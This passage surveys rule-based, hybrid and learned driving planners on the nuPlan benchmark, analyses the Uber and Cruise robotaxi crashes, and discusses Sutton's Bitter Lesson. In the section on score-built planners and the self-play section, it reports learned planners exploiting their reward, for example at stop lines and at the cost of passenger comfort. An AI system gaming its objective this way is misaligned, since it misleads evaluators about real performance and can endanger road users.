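The rise from 77 to 92 came from several steps combined. The reactive score fell to 89 without the sideways variations, 88 without the different speeds, and 86 without the forecast of other road users. PDM-Closed needed no training data, but people chose its settings by hand. It cannot change lanes, and it relies on an accurate map.

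### A network that changed only the forecast

PDM-Hybrid adds a network to PDM-Closed. The network adjusts the planned positions more than two seconds ahead to resemble what a human driver would do. In nuPlan, the controller that steers the vehicle uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so the vehicle drives exactly as it would under PDM-Closed. The open-loop score still doubled, from 42 to 84.

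When the researchers let the network adjust the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the reactive score fell from 92 to 58.

An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The competition averaged the open-loop score and the two closed-loop scores. Going by its Val14 results, PDM-Closed would have averaged about 76, behind three other entries. On that estimate, PDM-Hybrid needed its network to win, even though the network did not improve the driving. PDM-Hybrid is a hybrid system by the definition used so far, but its hand-written code made all the driving decisions.

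### Two planners under a shared check

In later hybrids, networks do help to drive. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines the rule-based planner PDM-Closed with FlowDrive\*, which is itself a hybrid. FlowDrive\* generates paths with a network trained on human driving, then applies hand-written post-processing. The network alone scores 85.4 in the reactive test, and the post-processing raises this to 93.0.

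Both planners propose a plan ten times a second. A shared check simulates each plan and rejects it if the vehicle would cause a collision within two seconds, again assuming that everyone else keeps going as before. If both plans pass, a scoring function modeled on nuPlan's own picks the better one. If both fail, the vehicle brakes hard in a straight line, which happened in only 197 of 166,806 time steps.

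In one scene, an oncoming car turns left across the vehicle's path. The check rejects both plans, and the vehicle brakes and passes safely behind the other car. With the check switched off, the two cars collide.

The check resembles a shield, but it assumes that other drivers will keep doing what they are doing, whereas the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues account for the worst case. It therefore does not guarantee safety.

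### Checking and choosing

Le Large and colleagues measured the two parts separately. The table shows reactive results on the 1,118 scenes of Val14. "Own check" means the planner's built-in safety check, which works only below 5 meters per second.

| Setup | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenes with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, own check | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive\*, own check | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
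| PDM-Closed, shared check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive\*, shared check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| Both planners, shared check | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

Checking cut collisions from 25 to 17 for one planner and from 25 to 15 for the other. Having both planners available brought no further reduction. The new setup also brakes about twice as hard in an emergency, at 8 m/s² instead of 4.05 m/s², which shortens the stopping distance at 10 m/s from 12.3 meters to 6.3 meters. The experiment does not separate the effect of harder braking from that of a stricter check.

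Choosing between the two planners raised the score from 93.37, for the better planner alone, to 94.18, and reduced the number of scenes with a score of zero from 23 to 17. If those six scenes then had typical scores, they account for about half a point of the 0.81-point gain.

Without the check, the pair caused 40 collisions and scored slightly less than FlowDrive\* with its own check, so choosing a plan by score alone did not help. The scoring function penalizes plans that lead to a collision, but a grazing contact lowers the score very little, and without the check nothing triggers the emergency brake.

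The researchers examined the 16 remaining collisions. Ten came from faults in the simulation, such as scenes that began an instant before an unavoidable crash or objects that appeared from nowhere. Two were the other driver's fault. The last four came from the simple forecast and errors in the recorded positions. If the original planners also had those ten simulation collisions, the check reduced their other collisions from 15 to six, a larger proportional reduction than in the totals.

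Choosing between the planners helped most in unfamiliar situations. On interPlan, a set of 80 unusual and crowded scenes, Mosaic scored 54.1, compared with 44.1 for FlowDrive\* and 41.2 for PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed did much better than FlowDrive\* in dense traffic, while FlowDrive\* did much better when pedestrians stepped into the road. Mosaic matched or beat the better planner in both cases. When crashed cars blocked the road, each planner scored zero alone and Mosaic scored 29.8, but that score is an average over only ten scenes and may come from about three successes.

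Switching between planners can also lower the score. In four of the 14 types of scene in Val14, Mosaic scored lower than the better of its two planners. The largest gap was 2.4 points, in scenes where the car was following another car.

### How learned planners caught up

Mosaic scored 94.18, narrowly beating the 93.8 of GIGAFLOW, a learned planner that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025. GIGAFLOW learned by self-play, with copies of its policy driving the other vehicles, and used no human driving data. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that it trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometers in ten days.

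In September 2026, a team at the carmaker Xiaomi published a learned planner that passed Mosaic. *DriveZero* (2026) describes the planner, DriveRL, as a network with 5.7 million parameters that controls steering and acceleration directly. It learned by trial and error in simulated traffic, starting from about 920,000 recorded scenes. Training took roughly 21 hours on 96 graphics processors.

| Planner | Type | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive |
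|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.21 | 85.37 |
| FlowDrive\* | Hybrid | 94.81 | 92.96 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | not given | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.56 | 94.18 |
| DriveRL | Learned | 95.16 | 94.25 |
| DriveRL with search | Hybrid | 95.54 | 94.53 |

The top planners' scores differ very little. Mosaic's lead of 0.38 over GIGAFLOW is equivalent to about four complete failures in 1,118 scenes, and DriveRL's lead of 0.07 over Mosaic is equivalent to less than one. On these results, a network can now make all the driving decisions in this test and do as well as the best combination of a network and rules.

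DriveRL has an optional search that works much like PDM-Closed. It takes the network's preferred action and up to 63 alternatives, simulates the next second of driving for each one, and scores it by adding a hand-written reward to the network's estimate of what follows. It switches to an alternative only if that scores clearly better. The search makes DriveRL a hybrid and raises its score by about 0.3 points in the reactive test and 0.4 in the non-reactive one.

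The learned planners still depend on hand-written code during training. DriveRL's hand-written reward penalizes serious errors such as collisions and combines six measures of driving quality. Neither DriveRL nor GIGAFLOW is strictly end-to-end, because both receive positions and maps instead of raw sensor data.

### Textbook planners on learned perception

A common objection to the rule-based results is that nuPlan's object positions are more accurate than those a car would have on the road. Software produced them after each drive was recorded and could use later frames to correct earlier ones, whereas a car has to rely on what its sensors and networks detect at that moment. Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the positions, and Urban Driver's score fell only from 67 to 64. They did not report the same test for a rule-based planner, whose score might fall further if a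 missing or falsely detected car triggers a fixed rule.

In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) compared hand-written planners with a learned one in November 2026. The test used UniAD, a 2023 network that turns camera images into a driving plan. Before planning, UniAD produces intermediate results that people can read, including detected vehicles, forecasts of their movements and an outline of the road. Look replaced only the last part of the network, the planner. The replacements had no detailed map and received the same intermediate results, with the same errors, as UniAD's own planner.

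Each of the sixteen planners combined one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of deciding how to drive along it. The best combination used hybrid A\*, a search over positions and headings that considers only curves a car can follow. ("Hybrid" does not refer to learning here.) An optimizer then adjusted acceleration and steering over three seconds to balance comfort, speed and distance from other vehicles.

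The test took place in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic camera images from real drives and adds cars. Its score multiplies the share of the route completed by the average quality of the driving. Over 436 scenes, UniAD's planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, with the best at 41.8, and the other seven scored lower.

The gain varied with what the added cars did.

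| Added car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 | +15.1 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 |
| Several kinds | 21.1 | 30.9 | +9.8 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | +8.1 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenes, although the system's perception usually provided enough information to avoid it. The textbook planner, which treats a detected car as an obstacle and searches for a way around it, hit the car in 13.

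The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's own planner against cars that steered at the vehicle. UniAD's forecasts did not predict that the other car would turn, so the textbook planner found no danger when it checked its path against them. Whether the cars collided then depended on timing. In the scenes where the textbook planner did worst by comparison, the vehicle drove faster under UniAD's planner and had already passed when the other car arrived.

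Swapping the planners also helps to locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner caused those crashes. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment does not show whether better perception would have helped.

The textbook planner starts more slowly than UniAD's, but caution does not explain its success. It gained 14.6 points in scenes where the two drove at nearly the same speed, and only 4.0 where it drove much more slowly.

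The headline figure of 41.8 is the best of sixteen attempts. The average of all sixteen is about 33.5, only 1.5 points above UniAD's planner. A developer choosing in advance would probably have picked the combination that did best on nuPlan, which scored 34.9 on HUGSIM. HUGSIM's scoring also ignores the direction of traffic, so a planner loses no points for using the oncoming lane. On nuPlan, which penalizes this, the combination that scored 41.8 on HUGSIM got 81.6 in the non-reactive test, well below PDM-Closed.

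UniAD was also three years old by then. On the same scenes, the newer learned model WA-JEPA scored 44.9. It did better than the textbook planner in the easier scenes but worse in the second-hardest group, where it scored 30.6 and the planner scored 34.8. Learned systems have scored up to 54.7 on other versions of the simulator, but comparisons across versions are rough because UniAD's score varies from 25.7 to 34.5 between them. The experiment shows that rules can work with imperfect perception, but not that they beat the best current networks.

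### Planners built around the score

PDM-Closed picks the proposal that does best on a copy of nuPlan's scoring rules, and Mosaic's scoring function is also close to those rules. Such planners may therefore look better on nuPlan than they would under any other measure of good driving.

Look's results suggest that the advantage is modest. The best of the textbook planners on nuPlan uses its own cost function and scored 90.4 in the reactive test, less than two points below PDM-Closed. Look had tuned this planner's settings on 84 training scenes using the official score, which helped its result.

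Learned planners can also exploit a score. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examined Plan-R1, a planner trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement. Reinforcement improved its nuPlan score and its progress, but also raised its peak jerk, the abrupt changes in acceleration that passengers feel as jolts. DriveRL's reward covers safety, traffic rules and comfort, much as nuPlan's score does. Any planner that optimizes a formula, whether during training or while driving, can do badly on whatever the formula does not capture.

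### More realistic traffic

Karnchanachari and colleagues raise another problem with the early results. In nuPlan's reactive test, IDM controls the surrounding vehicles, so planners derived from IDM may benefit from traffic that follows the same rules. The surrounding vehicles keep to the center of their lanes, never change lanes and respond only to what is directly in front of them.

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced this traffic with vehicles controlled by a network trained on recorded driving. These vehicles change lanes, cut in, and give way at junctions. The researchers tested the same planners in both kinds of traffic, on randomly chosen scenes and on hard ones.

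| Planner | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
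| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On random scenes, PDM-Closed lost one point and stayed in first place. On hard scenes, it lost almost eight points, and two learned planners overtook it. RasterModel, an older network, also did slightly worse, so the change in traffic did not favor every learned planner.

Cheng and colleagues chose the hard scenes because they were difficult for PDM-Closed, which puts that planner at a disadvantage in comparisons on them. DriveRL scores 89.2 on these scenes in IDM traffic, 14 points more than PDM-Closed. It is clearly better there, but the gap would probably be smaller on hard scenes chosen another way.

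The last row of the table suggests that the learned traffic has its own bias. The replay repeats the human driver's recorded path without reacting to anything, so it should do badly in traffic that responds freely, as it does with IDM. But in the learned traffic it beats every planner. The simulated vehicles evidently stay close to what the real ones did, and only those most relevant to the test vehicle react at all. This favors planners that drive like the person in the recording, as PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned to do.

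Peng and colleagues did not test GIGAFLOW, Mosaic or DriveRL. DriveRL trained partly in IDM traffic, so it may have the same advantage as the rule-based planners. The Xiaomi team also trained a version in which the policy controlled some of the other vehicles. This change brought little benefit on nuPlan, which the team attributes to the IDM traffic in the test. They still prefer that version for real roads.

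Networks trained by self-play can also fail in unfamiliar traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found that planners trained with a simple reward almost never caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but were much less reliable in IDM traffic, even after 100 billion training steps. GIGAFLOW reduces this problem by varying the reward between vehicles, so that some drive more aggressively than others and the policy trains with many driving styles.

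GIGAFLOW's training method is hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to train planners in a similar way for the Estonian city of Tartu. The planners negotiated intersections without collisions in specially constructed scenes, but their overall results fell short of GIGAFLOW's. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other drivers to make way. An explicit rule could require a stop at every mapped stop sign, but relying too much on other drivers is harder to fix with a rule.

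### Safety layers in production cars

Carmakers have adopted designs similar to Mosaic's shared check. NVIDIA supplies the software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA's driver-assistance system and planned to bring the system to US roads by the end of 2026. An end-to-end network does the core driving, while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel to keep the vehicle within defined limits. The system is level 2, so a human driver must supervise it at all times.

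Mercedes-Benz describes NVIDIA as its first strategic partner in automated driving and works with Momenta in China. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes the same pairing of learned and classical software for a future robotaxi service through Uber. That version is intended to reach level 4, where the car drives without human supervision under defined conditions, so there would be no attentive driver to back up the classical software.

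Waymo already carries passengers without a driver. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that a learned model generates the vehicle's path and a separate onboard layer verifies it. The model passes detailed learned signals between its parts, but it also produces explicit lists of objects and road features that the verification layer can check. UniAD's readable outputs made the planner swap possible in a similar way.

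Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer compares every proposed path with hard physical limits and traffic laws. It also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so the layer is not purely rule-based. A fixed speed limit works the same way every time, but a learned estimate of collision risk can be wrong, like the predicted masks in Craftax.

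Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, who warns against relying on a single end-to-end system because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo competes with companies that take that approach, so it has an interest in the argument. Waymo reports fewer than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have, but that figure is for the whole system, including its sensors, maps and learned driver. Neither Waymo nor NVIDIA says in these documents how often the safety layer overrules the network, or how the cars perform in simulation without that layer.

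## Robotaxi crashes in which programmed rules played a part

Carmakers publish little about how often the rules in their cars go wrong, but investigators have examined two crashes closely enough to show that programmed rules played a part. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters) while trying to pull over.

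In both cars, perception software passed a description of the scene to rules that helped decide what the car did. This arrangement can fail when a sound rule receives a wrong description, when a rule leaves out a case that occurs on real roads, or when a rule cancels a response that was already correct.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own experimental driving system. The car was driving itself at night at about 45 mph (72 km/h), without passengers. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

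| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
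| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB calculated that the car could have stopped before hitting her if it had begun braking fully within 3.5 seconds of first detecting her. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, however, the system predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

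### How a new label erased her movements

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary.

The car's software did a form of state tracking, but whenever an object's label changed, a rule made the software stop using the object's earlier positions and start again as if the object were new. The woman's earlier positions would have shown that she was moving sideways across the road.

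The software also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it consistently labeled the person a pedestrian, and it never labeled this woman as one. Adding the missing goal might therefore have made no difference by itself. Keeping her earlier positions would probably have helped more, because they were informative however the software labeled her.

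Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers and learned to watch for them in Uber's training course.

### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system correctly identified an imminent collision. Preventing it would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s², which triggered a rule called action suppression. The rule delayed braking for one second so that the software could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

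After that second, the system would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car traveling at 39 mph.

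Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary maneuvers. Sudden braking can lead to a rear-end crash. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed a false alarm.

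The car was about 22 meters from the woman when the delay began. By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, immediate braking within the system's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because a second limit restricted how quickly the braking could build up. Uber relaxed that limit after the crash. With the new limit and the same maximum braking, the estimated impact speed is about 23 mph.

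The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its driving system was active because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

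### The board's finding of cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

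The NTSB also found that three failings at Uber contributed to the crash: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones.

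Two further factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transportation department.

The NTSB did not mention the braking rule or the discarded positions in its statement of cause. In separate findings, it concluded that Uber did not adequately manage its software's known limitations and that the braking design increased the risk of testing on public roads. The braking rule is connected to the stated cause, because delaying braking for a second made sense only if somebody was watching the road.

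### Which faults mattered most in Tempe

The crash involved all three kinds of fault. The false inputs were the labels "vehicle" and "bicycle". It is reasonable to expect a cyclist to continue along a lane, but this woman was crossing it on foot. The omissions were a goal for jaywalkers and a way to handle an object whose label kept changing. The override was action suppression, which blocked braking after the system had correctly identified the danger.

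The false labels and the omissions delayed the car's response far more than the override did. Uber reran the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. The new version labeled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than four seconds left. Uber ran this test itself, and the new software contained several changes, so the result does not show how much each one helped.

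### A second collision in San Francisco

Five years later, a Cruise car with nobody on board was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated toward a crosswalk. A woman walked into it against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

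Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis of the crash that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, and the public version has long redactions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined its several timelines into one and examined the safety engineering, which the commissioned reports had left out. The main events, timed from the Cruise car's impact with the woman, were these:

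| Seconds from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | A fault monitor orders a stop | Not given |
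| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

After any collision, the software's Collision Detection Subsystem determined whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software worked out from the positions of tracked objects just before contact.

The car's own body blocked most of the relevant lidar sensors' view of the woman, so they could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This led to a stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

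The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabeled on the map, so the software rejected the position. After stopping for about a twentieth of a second, the car set off to find another position. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected only after it had begun to move.

A rule meant for mechanical malfunctions stopped the car. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. A monitor treated this mismatch as a fault and ordered a stop. Without that stop, the car might have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

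Cruise's rules handled unknown objects more cautiously than Uber's had. After a collision, they treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a person, so Exponent concluded that the software's intermittent failure to label the woman a pedestrian did not affect the pull-over. The software's error about her location did affect it.

### Whether the pull-over rule was sound

Exponent identifies the mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause of the pull-over and the map error as a contributing factor. By that account, the main problem was false inputs to a reasonable rule, since a car that has had a minor side collision should usually get out of traffic.

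Koopman faults the rule too. The car had tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, then lost her. Koopman argues that it should not have moved again without permission from the remote staff. If so, the rule omitted the important case of a person who disappears from tracking close to the car. This criticism is convincing because sensors work worst right next to a car and underneath it, and the rule relied on them there. Exponent itself says that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

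The pull-over also acted as an override, because it moved a car that had already stopped and should have stayed where it was. But the false inputs triggered it, whereas in Tempe the braking rule held back the brakes even though the software had identified the danger correctly.

### The learned part of the Cruise car

Cruise used a deep learning model to predict how other road users would move. While the woman was walking across the car's lane, the model predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in 2.6 seconds. The prediction was correct, but Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to protect the pedestrian. A programmed rule to slow down would have left the car farther away when the Nissan hit her,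 though nobody has calculated whether that would have prevented the second collision.

The software also checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the car's own path, but not whether they would collide with each other. By 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision.

Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the car might not have been able to avoid her. But it also calculates that braking would have prevented the impact if the software had commanded it by the time she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. The software sent the command about half a second after she landed.

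### School buses and a change in prediction

A December 2025 recall involved a similar interaction between prediction and priorities. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 copies of its driving software. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

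The software included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. These features had not caused this problem before August 2025, when Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes classified the car as being in a bus's way and prioritized moving aside over staying stopped.

The car had responded correctly to the bus, but another feature overrode that response. A false input seems to have triggered the override, as in San Francisco. The recall also involved a cause that examining a rule by itself would not reveal. Engineers changed another part of the system, which made features cause this behavior when they had not done so before. Waymo does not say whether the features are hand-written or learned, so the recall is weaker evidence about programmed rules than the two crashes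 are.

Other recalls are harder to classify. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes a recall document saying that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. Detection evidently worked, but the response was inadequate. The cause could equally be a missing rule or a network trained on too few examples of floods.

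### What a purely learned system might have done

An end-to-end network in the Uber car would not have labeled objects, so it would have had no rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever her label changed. It might have detected her steady movement across the road and braked early, or it might have missed her if its training data contained few people pushing bicycles across dark roads.

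A learned system would still have to balance missed dangers against false alarms. If training penalized unnecessary hard braking, the network might also learn to wait before braking, and engineers couldn't remove that wait the way they could remove a one-second delay written in code.

If a network trained to imitate human drivers had been controlling the car in the San Francisco crash, its training data would have included almost no examples of driving with a person under the car. It could have stayed still because drivers usually stop after a collision, or pulled over because they usually clear the road afterward. Cruise's learned prediction model failed to predict that the woman would end up in the car's lane, but it was only one part of the system, so its failure is weak evidence of what an end-to-end network would have done.

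A single crash cannot show which of two systems is safer. Engineers can replay it with different software, as Uber did, but software that avoids the crash may fail in situations the old software handled well. Comparing the systems requires measuring how often each has serious crashes, which takes an enormous amount of driving. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that its software fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a different system had such collisions less than once in 100 million miles, its developers would need about 300 million miles of driving without one.

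### Repairing a rule after a crash

Because the rules were explicit, investigators could identify which ones had contributed, and engineers could change them. Uber removed the action-suppression delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to include crossing anywhere among a pedestrian's possible goals. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on during self-driving. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

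Cruise filed a recall of 950 vehicles in November 2023, about a month after its crash, and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. Waymo began installing its correction for school buses six days after deciding to release it and finished within another two weeks.

Readable rules help outsiders only if the company discloses them. Cruise redacted most of the details of how its software chose a response to a collision, so other engineers cannot check the rule or look for the same mistake in their own cars.

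Fixing the rule that investigators identified can also leave wider questions open. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. The recall changed only what a car did after a collision. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, saying that Cruise had issued the recall and no longer had any cars on public roads.

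## Systems from which hand-written code was removed

Uber and Cruise corrected their rules after the crashes. Other developers have replaced hand-written code with neural networks and reported results that were as good or better. Similarly, in driving research, the learned planner GIGAFLOW scored within a point of the best hybrids on the nuPlan benchmark.

The conclusions we can draw from these cases depend on what the deleted code did. Some code compensates for a weak model, for example by listing the files it should read first, and a better model can make that code unnecessary. Other code enforces a requirement, such as a shop's rule that refunds must go to the original card. The shop wants its agent to follow that rule however capable the agent is.

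### Sutton's argument

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that most researchers assume the computing power available to an agent will stay the same. If it did, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve the agent. But the cost of computing falls exponentially, so far more computing power becomes available within slightly more time than a typical project takes. Methods that can use it then overtake those that rely on their designers' knowledge.

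Building in knowledge could in principle coexist with relying on search or learning, but Sutton argues that it rarely does. Researchers who spend time on one approach have less for the other, and they grow attached to the one they have invested in. Built-in knowledge also complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. As a result, such knowledge repeatedly helps at first, but then progress levels off and a rival based on search or learning eventually wins.

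In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Programs that combined search with learning from self-play had similar success in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features such as edges with deep networks.

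This history supports other methods besides end-to-end learning. Programmers write search algorithms by hand, and Sutton notes that learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. Modern vision networks also keep a few built-in ideas, such as convolution. Sutton wants researchers to build in the methods an agent uses to make discoveries but leave out the discoveries themselves. DriveRL's optional search over possible actions fits that advice about as well as its network does.

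Sutton's argument is also about the long run. He accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and he gives no way to predict when a particular piece of it will become a burden. The Hybrid Code Network is an example. Its hand-written code reduced the number of training dialogs it needed, and language models later made much of that reduction unnecessary, but a company that needed a phone dialer in 2017 still had good reason to write the code.

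### Rules about what is permitted

Sutton's examples concern knowledge about how to solve a problem. The chess researchers who lost had encoded ideas about good play. The winning program still contained the rules of chess and searched only legal moves.

With more computation, an agent may find a better opening in a game, but it can't work out that a particular shop refunds only to the original card. The shop made that rule and could change it at any time, so somebody has to tell the agent.

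A supporter of end-to-end learning can reply that the company only needs to put its policy in the prompt, because a capable model may follow it so reliably that a check in code adds only cost and false alarms. The customer service tests lend this some support, since ToolGuard's checks made the strongest agent worse, but the smaller Gemma 4 often broke the retail policy without checks. Whether a prompt is enough therefore depends on the model and on how much harm a rare violation would do.

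Hand-written code can serve more than one purpose. A speed limit on a robot arm may be required by law, may make up for a model's poor judgment about nearby people, or both. A better model removes the second reason for the limit, but a limit required by law has to stay.

### Software repair with and without a fixed procedure

The clearest evidence that hand-written code has become less necessary comes from software repair. The usual test, SWE-bench, uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code, edits the files, and succeeds if the edited code passes hidden tests.

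In July 2024 Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues at the University of Illinois released Agentless, a system for repairing software bugs in which hand-written code, rather than the language model, sets the order of the steps. The model first locates the fault, narrowing the search from files to functions to lines, and then writes several possible repairs. Agentless tests these repairs, discards those that break existing features and chooses among the rest by majority vote.

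With GPT-4o, the first version solved 27.3% of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.34 per problem. A later version cost an average of $0.70 per problem and solved 32.0%, more than any other open-source system at the time, including agents that chose their own steps. Xia and colleagues argued that the models of 2024 used complicated tools badly and seldom recovered from mistakes, which the fixed procedure gave them fewer chances to make.

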